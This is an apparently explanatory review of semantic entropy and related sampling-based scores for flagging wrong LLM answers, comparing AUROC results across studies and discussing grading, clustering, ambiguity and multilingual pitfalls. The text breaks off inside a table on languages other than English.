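KLE = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)

This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems. Dividing the Picasso matrix by 3 gives eigenvalues of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10, and an entropy of 0.91. The version that performed best in their experiments first turns the similarities into a "heat kernel", which spreads similarity through the network as heat spreads through a material. "Málaga" and "Barcelona" would then become slightly more similar because both are linked to "Spain".

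The table below compares the Picasso answers with three identical answers and with three that have nothing in common.

| Score | Identical | Málaga, Spain, Barcelona | Nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average distance | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Eigenvalue score | 1 | 1.83 | 3 |
| Kernel language entropy, simple version | 0 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

Discrete semantic entropy has the same value in the last two columns because every answer is alone in its cluster. The other scores reflect the partial agreement between "Spain" and both cities. They also use every pair of answers, so they don't depend on the order of the samples, whereas greedy clustering can. Nikitin and colleagues proved that kernel language entropy includes semantic entropy as a special case, in which all the similarity lies within the clusters and the weights are suitably chosen.

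Row totals can also rank individual answers. Dividing them by 3 gives "Spain" a confidence of 0.67 and the two cities 0.50 each. Lin and colleagues found that scores for individual answers usually predicted whether an answer was correct better than one score for the whole question. But these scores can favor vague answers. "Spain" is the vaguest answer here, and it gets the highest confidence because it partly agrees with each of the others.

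The measure of similarity between answers matters more than the formula that turns it into a score. Lin and colleagues got similar results from average distance, eigenvalues and eccentricity, but entailment worked better than word overlap or the absence of contradiction. They asked a model why the plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, and its ten answers included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of these answers contradict each other, so a score based on contradiction indicated low uncertainty. The score based on entailment indicated high uncertainty, because the answers didn't support each other.

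### Do graded scores work better?

Nikitin and colleagues compared kernel language entropy with semantic entropy and other methods on 12 models and five question sets. For Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the two largest models, the heat-kernel version of kernel language entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the five sets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy.

A later comparison found a much smaller advantage. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, ran the main methods on the same samples from four newer models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and four question sets. Averaging their results over all the models and sets gives these figures:

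| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.814 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.808 |
| Eccentricity | 0.802 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.800 |
| Number of clusters | 0.791 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.782 |

Li and Du's own method, which lets an answer belong partly to several clusters, reached 0.819. The scores span less than four points, and counting the clusters scores about one point lower than semantic entropy. It isn't clear why the gap was so much larger in 2024. The models were different, and the earlier study included arithmetic problems, where kernel language entropy had one of its biggest leads. For short factual questions, an office would probably gain little by replacing semantic entropy with a more complicated score.

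Li and Du's results also support using entailment to measure similarity. On the smallest model, their method scored 0.794 when it relied almost entirely on embeddings, 0.804 when it relied almost entirely on entailment, and 0.809 with an equal mixture. They suggest that embeddings capture whether two answers are about the same topic but can miss that one contradicts the other. Missing a contradiction would be dangerous if, for example, one answer said "KRAS G12C" and another said "KRAS G12D".

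### From biographies to competition mathematics

All these experiments used factual questions, simple arithmetic or short biographies. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the SelfCheckGPT approach also works on difficult mathematics. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write five solutions to each of 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. They graded one solution per problem and compared it with the others. Only 137 of the graded solutions were fully correct.

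Because 86 percent of the solutions were wrong, random scores would get an area of 86.3 for finding wrong solutions and 13.7 for finding correct ones. The table compares the results with those for the GPT-3 biographies. Each cell gives the area for finding errors, then the area for finding correct text.

| Check | Biographies | AIME solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, judged by GPT-4o | 94.0 / 74.1 | 93.9 / 24.3 |
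| Prompt, judged by GPT-3.5 | 93.4 / 67.1 | 95.7 / 57.0 |
| Entailment | 92.5 / 66.1 | 87.6 / 17.5 |
| Rarest token | 85.6 / 58.5 | 85.7 / 14.9 |
| Chance | 73.0 / 27.0 | 86.3 / 13.7 |

On AIME, only the prompt version still gives a clear signal. The entailment version, which did so well on biographies, is barely above chance at either detecting wrong solutions or recognizing correct ones, and the rarest-token version is no better than guessing. Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the checks struggle to recognize correct solutions but detect wrong ones well. The second claim is too generous. As a judge, GPT-3.5 recognized correct solutions much better than GPT-4o did, despite being older and weaker. GPT-4o was judging its own work, but the experiment doesn't establish whether that explains the difference.

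Training judges for mathematics didn't solve the problem. One such judge, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, caught essentially all the wrong solutions but recognized none of the correct ones. Its F1 score for finding errors, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93, the same as it would have been if the judge had flagged all 998 solutions.

Mathematical solutions are hard to compare partly because they are long and their wording is a poor guide to whether they agree. Two solutions can share nearly every step but end with different answers, or reach the same answer by different methods. Voting avoids this problem by comparing only the final answers, which on AIME are always whole numbers. Muhammed and colleagues recommend choosing answers by agreement between solutions, but they didn't test vote share as a check.

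## How well does semantic entropy predict wrong answers?

The best-known evidence comes from the question-answering experiments in the *Nature* paper, where semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Tests on newer models have produced AUROCs from roughly chance to 0.83. Much of that variation seems to come from how researchers ran and graded the tests.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models that anyone could download: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD (general-knowledge questions about Wikipedia passages), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary-school arithmetic problems).

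Some of these questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer. The researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Their results apply to a model that answers from memory and are weaker evidence about a system that looks things up first.

OpenAI's GPT-4 marked the answers. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and output yes or no depending on whether the two answers meant the same thing.

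One question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. The answer from Llama 2 Chat 70B was that it regulates the mTOR signalling pathway. Further samples from the model linked the protein to the cell's internal skeleton, meiosis and lipid metabolism. The mTOR answer was wrong, and the entropy was high because no two of the answers had the same meaning.

The researchers compared semantic entropy with three other scores:

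- Naive entropy uses the same samples but skips the grouping by meaning.
- P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own proposed answer is true. In this version, the model first saw its ten sampled answers, along with up to 20 solved examples from the same question set.
- A classifier on hidden states predicts from the numbers in the model's last layer whether the answer will be right. It needs training on questions with known answers, and the researchers set aside 400 per question set for this. A small classifier of this kind is often called a probe.

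These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.687 |

The most informative comparison is between naive and semantic entropy, because both scores use the same samples. Grouping the answers by meaning improved prediction by about ten points.

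Semantic entropy kept its advantage across models, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might catch up in very capable models. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, which is a serious weakness for an office whose questions change over time.

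An average over question sets can hide large differences between them. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* repeated the test on the same five sets with Falcon 7B, one of the original six models. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on BioASQ and 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.72 on Google searches, 0.70 on arithmetic and 0.67 on SQuAD. These scores average 0.74, a little below the range in the *Nature* paper.

Chance accounts for some of this variation. With 400 questions, an AUROC near 0.79 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues gave no standard error for their averages because they considered consistency across question sets a better guide. This seems reasonable, since the choice of questions can evidently change the result by more than 0.05.

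### What 0.79 means for someone who relies on the flag

An AUROC of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 79 percent of the time. It doesn't measure the percentage of flagged answers that are wrong or the percentage of errors the flag catches, which also depend on how often the model is wrong and where the office sets its threshold.

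Consider again the office that receives 1,000 answers a day, 100 of them wrong, and has time to check 200. The AUROC alone doesn't determine how many errors its staff will find. But a rough estimate is possible if the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width:

| AUROC | Errors found in 200 checks | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 70 |
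| 0.70 | 42 | 58 |
| 0.79 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.90 | 76 | 24 |

With an AUROC of 0.79, the staff find nearly three times as many errors as they would by checking at random. They also read 144 correct answers to find those 56 errors, and 44 errors get through. Among the 800 answers that nobody checks, the error rate falls from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. So the flag is a good way to decide what to check first, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an answer is right. (Real entropy scores don't follow bell curves. Many of them tie at exactly zero, so an office's own results could differ a good deal from the table.)

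Farquhar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. GPT-4 marked every kind of mistake as wrong, including mistakes that the tested model repeats, which the method isn't meant to find. Excluding those would raise the AUROC. This is correct, but it matters more to researchers than to users, who are exposed to all the errors and are better served by the 0.79 figure that includes them.

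### Are most errors confabulations?

In the *Nature* paper, semantic entropy did better than the classifier on hidden states, even though it can detect only errors that vary between samples and the classifier can in principle detect any kind. Farquhar and colleagues take this to suggest that confabulations are a main category of error in real models.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because a weak classifier would explain the result equally well. The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, and it had to learn from a few hundred examples with thousands of numbers each. The work that inspired it had fine-tuned an entire language model for the task. Even if only a third of errors were confabulations, a method that was very good at detecting those could still beat a classifier that was poor at detecting every kind of error.

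Later results make this explanation more plausible. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on the same answers from newer models. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states, had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy on all four main models, by 12 to 18 points. Neither beating semantic entropy nor losing to it is likely to show much about the mix of errors, because if losing showed that most errors are confabulations, beating it should show that most are not.

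There is a better argument for the same conclusion, and it needs only the figure of 0.79. Let c be the share of wrong answers for which the samples fall into more than one meaning cluster. For the remaining wrong answers, all the samples have the same meaning. The AUROC is then a weighted average over the two groups:

AUROC = c × A(varied) + (1 − c) × A(repeated)

Here A(varied) is the AUROC for the first group of errors against the correct answers, and A(repeated) is the AUROC for the second. A(varied) can't be more than 1. A(repeated) can't be more than 0.5, because an answer whose samples all agree has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score. It can tie with a correct answer, but it can't rank above one. An AUROC of 0.79 therefore requires

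0.79 ≤ c + 0.5 × (1 − c)

which gives c ≥ 0.58. Averaged over the 30 combinations, at least 58 percent of the wrong answers came from questions on which the model's samples disagreed.

This supports the view that many errors vary between samples, at least for these models answering from memory. It doesn't prove that 58 percent were confabulations. The samples may have disagreed only because the entailment judge treated two wordings of one answer as different answers, or because one sample in ten differed from a false answer the model had learned. The bound is also much weaker at lower scores. With an AUROC of 0.60, it guarantees only that at least 20 percent of errors vary.

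### Results on newer models

*OpenHalDet* is the broadest comparison so far. Li and colleagues used 17 datasets, covering question answering, summarization, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Their four main models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. They reused the same five samples per question for every method that needs them.

The table gives the range across the four models, first for the average over all tasks and then for TriviaQA alone. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Self-evaluation prompts the model to assess whether its answer is correct, much like P(True).

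| Score | All tasks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.62–0.70 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Perplexity | 0.65–0.73 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67–0.72 | 0.76–0.88 |
| SAPLMA (classifier on hidden states) | 0.73–0.78 | 0.83–0.92 |

Semantic entropy ranked last in this group, below even perplexity, which needs no samples beyond the original answer. On summaries it was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.56. It did no better with a larger model, averaging 0.62 on Llama 3.3 70B, which Li and colleagues tested on seven of the datasets.

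These are poor results, but they probably understate what the method can do. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, tests the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same question set, TriviaQA, and both teams used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers. Janiak and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy, while Li and colleagues got 0.71. A difference that large has to come from other details of the experiments.

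The studies also differed in the number of samples, ten in the first and five in the second, and in how they treated refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted a refusal as an error, while Li and colleagues left refusals out. If a model refuses in some samples and guesses in others, its samples will disagree, so counting refusals as errors could make semantic entropy seem to predict errors better.

Li and colleagues also weight each sample by its probability, and the procedure they describe does not include length normalization. This could make semantic entropy much less reliable on long answers. Suppose two contradictory answers each have 100 tokens, with average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85. The first answer as a whole is then about 300 times as probable as the second and gets 99.7 percent of the weight. The entropy is 0.02, whereas an equal split would give 0.69. If their code works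 this way, it would help explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.62 on mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning. Discrete semantic entropy would avoid the problem.

The results for SelfCheckGPT also suggest that the samples contained more information than semantic entropy captured. Both methods used the same five samples and entailment model, but on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.71. SelfCheckGPT has the advantage of scoring the specific answer under review. With Llama 3.3 70B, however, the scores were close, at 0.72 and 0.70.

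*OpenHalDet* overstates how well the scores predict wrong answers, because Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score after seeing the test results. If high values went with correct answers, they reversed the score, which is why no AUROC in their tables is below 0.50. An office can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which answers are correct. The effect is largest for small test sets. One set of programming problems had only 33 usable answers from Llama 3.2 3B. Semantic entropy's AUROC there was 0.60, but with so few answers, choosing the better direction would lift even random scores to an average of roughly 0.59.

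#### Very small models

Semantic entropy looks even worse in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which tested six detection methods on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets, for 600 answers in total. Self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.69 and a self-consistency check had 0.64. Semantic entropy had 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and reached 0.53 only after Cherif reversed the score.

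Cherif's explanation is that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in many different ways. The results for the separate question sets don't fit this well. Misconceptions should cause the most trouble on TruthfulQA, which was designed to elicit them, but the reversed score did worst there, at 0.45, so the normal score was slightly better than chance. The reversal helped most on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but the models got only five of their 200 answers wrong there, which is far too few to tell whether a score works.

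The totals are also hard to interpret, because Cherif pooled three question sets with very different error rates. The models were wrong on 93 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, 74 percent of the Google searches and 2.5 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions. A detector that ignored the answers and ranked TruthfulQA questions highest, Google searches next and ARC-Challenge questions lowest would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91, far better than any of the six real methods. A method's pooled score can therefore go up or down depending on how it responds to the type of question, even if the method can't separate right from wrong answers within any one set.

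#### Short factual questions

The results are much better for the kind of question that semantic entropy was designed for. Janiak and colleagues used the *Nature* sampling procedure with two newer models and got these figures:

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B (version 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| NQ-Open | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.71 |

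*Semantic Energy* (2025) gives a similar figure of 0.72 for Qwen3-8B on the CSQA question set, and Li and Du's comparison of graded scores gave an average of 0.80 across four small, recent models. The method can still fail badly on some questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 0.70 on one dataset and 0.46 on another, where almost none of the answers were correct.

On short factual questions, a careful implementation on a recent small model will probably reach an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80. In the office example, it would find roughly 42 to 57 of the 100 errors. It would be unwise to assume similar results for summaries or long calculations.

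#### Reasoning models

There is little evidence on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The most relevant study is *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested 12 models, including two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning). *PARALLAX* ran all 22 of its detection methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. It tested the other models, including the two reasoning models, with only SelfCheckGPT and two classifiers on hidden states.

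On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, the classifiers reached an AUROC of up to 0.91. Methods without labelled examples to learn from stayed near chance on every model. This is discouraging for sampling checks on reasoning models, but it isn't a test of semantic entropy on them. The research on binary agreement found that vote share tracked correctness in reasoning models, so repeated sampling can still be informative when the final answers are easy to compare.

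*OpenHalDet*, *HalluScan* and *PARALLAX* all use models that researchers can run themselves, with at most 72 billion parameters. None of them covers a leading commercial model, although discrete semantic entropy could be tested on one. Until someone does that, an office that uses a commercial model will have to measure the AUROC on its own questions.

### How far can the evaluations be trusted?

Every AUROC depends on which answers are marked wrong. Researchers automate the marking because there can be tens of thousands of answers, and critics have found faults in most of their methods.

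#### Marking by shared words

Many studies grade an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its score combines the share of the answer's words that are in that sequence with the share of the reference's words that are. Researchers often mark an answer as wrong if the score is below 0.3.

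Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". The only shared word, "Paris", makes up one sixth of the reply and all of the reference, so the score is 2 × (1/6 × 1)/(1/6 + 1), or 0.29. ROUGE-L therefore marks this correct answer as wrong. "It is Paris" would score 0.50 and pass.

Janiak and colleagues compared this kind of marking with human judgment by having three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ROUGE-L scored 0.14 against the human verdicts and GPT-4o mini scored 0.72. About 60 percent of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were right according to the human markers. The researchers chose many answers on which the two automatic methods disagreed, so both methods probably do better on ordinary answers.

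Switching from ROUGE-L to GPT-4o mini changed the apparent quality of many detection methods. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Semantic entropy was affected less than most. Its average AUROC over three question sets fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the main *Nature* results. Farquhar and colleagues recognized that word overlap fails when a full sentence is compared with a short reference, so they used GPT-4 instead. They kept a word-overlap rule only for a separate experiment with very short answers.

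#### Scores that track length

Answer length causes a further problem in the Paris example. ROUGE-L and a score based on an answer's total probability both penalize the longer answer. The uncertainty score then appears to have predicted an error, when both measures have only responded to length.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that the AUROC is systematically wrong if the same irrelevant property affects both the uncertainty score and the marking. A larger test set won't remove this bias, which can change which method appears best. Length is the most severe case the paper identifies, but writing style or vocabulary could have the same effect.

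Janiak and colleagues found that simple measures of length, such as the average length of the sampled answers or how much it varies, could match or beat semantic entropy. Length may predict only errors in how the answers were marked, which would make it useless to a reviewer. Or models may write longer answers, or answers that vary more in length, when they are guessing, which would make length a useful signal that takes almost no computation to measure. Only tests with reliable marking can show which explanation is right. In either case, a new detection method should outperform simple length measures before anyone generates ten extra samples to use it.

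#### Test sets that give away the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a different fault in four of the six test sets they examined. In their set-up, the prompt for these sets contains both a correct and a false answer, which differ in style. On HaluEval, one of the four, a simple comparison of the two texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without a language model. A classifier on hidden states can pick up the same differences in style and appear to detect errors.

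On RAGTruth, where models answered freely from supplied documents and human experts marked the answers, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, with semantic entropy near chance. *OpenHalDet* reports similar scores for semantic entropy on RAGTruth, from 0.51 to 0.61. These results matter for any office whose system answers from the office's own documents, because the typical error there is a claim that the documents don't support.

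The *Nature* experiments don't have this fault, since each model wrote its own answers and the prompt contained only the question.

#### Language models judging language models

In the *Nature* experiments, one language model answers the questions, a second groups the answers by meaning, and a third marks them. Verspoor (2024) pointed this out in *'Fighting fire with fire'*, a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?*, she wrote that evaluating the method this way "does seem circular, and might be biased."

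Farquhar and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They checked the automatic marking against human judgments and chose GPT-4 because it gave the best results of the methods they tried. Marking was also easier than answering the questions, because GPT-4 was given the reference answer.

Random mistakes in marking would not flatter the method anyway. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, about 26 percent of the answers that GPT-4o mini marked as wrong were right according to people. If mistakes like these are unrelated to entropy, they pull the AUROC toward 0.5. A true value of 0.79 would appear as

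0.5 + (1 − 0.26) × (0.79 − 0.5) = 0.71

So if the marking was careless but unbiased, semantic entropy is better than its published scores.

Verspoor's objection is more serious if the mistakes are related to entropy. GPT-3.5 did the grouping and GPT-4 the marking, and two models from the same company may make similar errors. Suppose both are too strict about dates. Asked for the year of an event, a model answers "1934" in some samples and "the mid-1930s" in others. GPT-3.5 puts these in separate clusters, which raises the entropy. GPT-4 then marks "the mid-1930s" as wrong because the reference answer is "1934". Semantic entropy is credited with predicting an error that a person might not have counted as one. Naive entropy has no grouping step, so it would benefit less, and part of the ten-point gap between the two could come from shared errors like this.

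A general check on GPT-4's accuracy can't rule this out, because its marks could match people's on nearly all answers and still be wrong on the ones that GPT-3.5 had split. The most direct test would be for people to mark those answers. Another option is to use unrelated models for grouping and marking. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues used a RoBERTa entailment model for grouping and GPT-4o mini for marking, and semantic entropy still reached 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA. Shared biases between the grouping and marking models are therefore unlikely to explain most of its success on trivia questions.

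## Why are some correct answers flagged?

In the office example, where the score has an AUROC of 0.79, staff read 144 correct answers to find 56 errors. Some of those correct answers deserve a check because the model was guessing and happened to be right. Others are false alarms, where the score is high even though the model's answers agree or differ for a harmless reason. Many false alarms start in the clustering step, which groups answers by meaning.

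### One meaning in two clusters

In one example from Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the samples they print give the date 1 October 1998, and a third gives only the year, 1998. The software put the date and the year in separate clusters and predicted a confabulation. Naive entropy, which skips the grouping, would not have flagged the answer.

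The entailment judge correctly put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate clusters, because the two-way test requires each answer to imply the other, and "1998" doesn't imply "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues comment that the difference between a day and a year probably doesn't matter for this question but could matter for another. Someone checking a filing deadline, for example, needs the day.

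Correct answers can also be flagged when one is more precise than another. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". Longer answers are more likely to differ in this way. If the question is which country Marie Curie was born in, "Poland" and "She was born in Warsaw, Poland" are both correct, but only the second mentions Warsaw. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) argues that semantic entropy becomes less effective as newer models write longer sentences, partly because it ignores how close two clusters are.

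A single wrong split has a large effect on the score. Suppose all ten samples correctly name KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib, but the judge fails to match one of them because of its wording. The entropy should be 0, but the nine-to-one split raises it to 0.33, the same as if one sample had really named G12D. More mistakes raise it further:

| How the software groups ten agreeing samples | Entropy |
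|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9/1 | 0.33 |
| 8/2 | 0.50 |
| 8/1/1 | 0.64 |

Many correct answers tie at zero, so one wrong split moves an answer ahead of all of them in the queue.

One remedy is a looser matching rule. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted it. This rule would merge "1998" with "1 October 1998" and remove the false alarm. But it could also hide the disagreement between "Málaga" and "Barcelona" in the Picasso example, because "Spain" would match both.

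### Different meanings in one cluster

Farquhar and colleagues also found a case of the opposite mistake, where their system merged answers that differ. When the question was what encephalitis inflames, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. Encephalitis is specifically an inflammation of the brain, and the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord. The two phrases would be close enough in many other contexts.

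Suppose a model answers "brain" in five samples and "central nervous system" in the other five. Correct clustering gives an entropy of 0.69. Merging the two answers into one cluster gives an entropy of 0, the same as if all ten samples had been "brain". The model could then give a user the wrong answer without a flag, even though its samples disagreed.

Wrongly splitting answers that mean the same thing takes up some of a reviewer's time, while wrongly merging answers that differ can let an error through. An office that loosens its matching rule to reduce false alarms should therefore check which answers the new rule merges, as well as how many flags disappear.

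### How accurate is the grouping?

In the 2023 check by Kuhn and colleagues, with 300 hand-labelled generations per question set, the entailment judge was right 92.7 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA. (Their appendix gives 95.3 percent for CoQA.)

An error rate of a few percent per comparison can become a much higher rate per question, because each question needs several comparisons. If ten samples all agree, the software has to match nine of them with the first. If each comparison had an independent 92.7 percent chance of being right, all nine would be right only 51 percent of the time (0.927 to the ninth power). At 95.5 percent, the figure is 66 percent. The real rate of wrong splits is probably lower, because samples often repeat the same words and the judge should have little trouble with those.

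Correctly answered questions averaged 1.89 clusters on TriviaQA and 1.27 on CoQA. Both averages would be 1 if the clustering were perfect and the model always gave the same answer. Some of the extra clusters must reflect real disagreement between answers. Others may come from splitting answers that mean the same thing, but the averages don't show how many.

Later checks give similar results. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94 percent accuracy for a larger DeBERTa judge. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 first assessed whether each cluster held a single meaning and whether clusters overlapped, and the researchers then reviewed its verdicts. Such a review is a weaker check than labelling the answers independently, because people may accept a plausible verdict too easily.

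*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that clustering by a general-purpose language model is reliable, and supports this with what appears to be the same audit. In that audit, however, the small entailment judge did the clustering and the general-purpose model only checked it.

The choice between the two kinds of judge may matter less than it seems. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic clusters with clusters made by people and found that a small entailment judge that didn't see the question did about as well as a general-purpose model. This is a little surprising, since the encephalitis example depends on the question. Such cases may be too rare to affect an average, but an office with many specialist questions could encounter them more often.

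### Refusals among the samples

A correct answer can be flagged because the model declined to answer in some samples. If nine samples give "KRAS G12C" and in one the model responds that it cannot confirm the target, the refusal forms its own cluster and the entropy is 0.33, even though no sample contradicts the answer. The refusal does suggest some uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence of an error than a sample with a different protein, which would produce the same score.

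A model that consistently declines to answer can also appear to give many different answers, because the judge can put refusals with the same content but different wording in separate clusters. Most of the clustering errors in the 2026 audit were of this kind.

Farquhar and colleagues added a rule to handle this problem when they tested GPT-4 on biographies. If more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", they set the uncertainty to its maximum. This makes sense when the model is refusing, but it can also flag correct answers. Nobody knows who wrote *Beowulf*, so a model that correctly answered "unknown" every time would get the maximum uncertainty score. It would be safer to count refusals separately and show the reviewer the number.

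### Questions with several right answers

Even with perfect clustering, some correct answers would be flagged, because some questions have more than one right answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use the request "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a model says "Royalists" in five samples and "Parliamentarians" in the other five, the entropy is 0.69, although all ten answers are correct. Ten different correct answers to a request for a desert animal would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

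Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data, and epistemic when it comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to doubt an answer, but semantic entropy combines the two, and Farquhar and colleagues state that they don't try to separate them.

Goloburda and colleagues measured how much this matters by writing 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has exactly one right answer, and the second accepts any of several answers. The third replaces specific names in the first with vague expressions, so nobody can answer it without asking for clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and graded each score by its prediction rejection ratio. This ratio compares the improvement from removing the most uncertain answers with the improvement from a perfect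 ranking. Random removal gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Entropy without grouping | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.587 | 0.611 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.425 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, mixed with vague questions | 0.444 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
| All of these together | 0.425 | 0.426 | 0.319 |

Semantic entropy lost more than a quarter of its value when questions had several right answers. It still held up better than asking the model how confident it was, which scored slightly higher in the first row but much lower in the second. Grouping answers by meaning barely helped in any row, whereas it added ten points in the *Nature* experiments.

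When a question has several right answers, the scores overstate uncertainty, so correct answers may be flagged. When a question is vague, the scores can understate uncertainty, because a model may answer the same interpretation every time. Goloburda and colleagues counted any definite answer to a vague question as wrong, so a definite answer with low entropy is an error that the score fails to flag.

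#### How common are ambiguous questions?

Users' questions are often ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites earlier research that found ambiguity in more than half of a set of natural queries. One example is a question about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite under the continents and mafic rock (dark rock such as basalt) under the oceans. Even in TriviaQA, which researchers usually treat as unambiguous, about 16 percent of the questions are ambiguous.

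Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but changed much less on ambiguous ones. They describe a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that scores based on consistency are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question itself adds no uncertainty. The figures from Goloburda and colleagues show that the scores can still be useful without that guarantee.

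A reviewer can't tell from the score which kind of uncertainty caused it. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 for distinguishing ambiguous from unambiguous questions on AmbigQA, a dataset built to study ambiguity. A classifier on the model's internal activations reached 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used predictions of ambiguity to decide how much weight to give an uncertainty score, which improved the prediction rejection ratio of some scores by more than 10 points. However, their method needs training on questions with known answers.

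A reviewer can often recognize the problem much more easily by looking at the clusters. If one cluster contains the answer "granite" and the other "basalt", the reviewer may see that both are right and ask the user which part of the crust they meant. The flag is useful in that case, even though the model's answer was defensible.

Ambiguity can also inflate the published AUROCs. If a question has two correct answers, "granite" and "basalt", but the test set lists only "granite", a high score for "basalt" counts as a correctly predicted error when it is a false alarm.

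### Languages other than English

Most entailment judges learned from English text, so researchers working in other languages may need a different way to group answers. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used LaBSE, a model that turns sentences from many languages into comparable embeddings. They grouped answers whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75, a threshold they chose after native speakers evaluated the results. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.)

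They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, drawing 20 samples per question. The table averages the results over the four models and three sets of factual questions, which ask for a place's capital, country or official language.

| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of a classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
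| English | 79% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| German | 63% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
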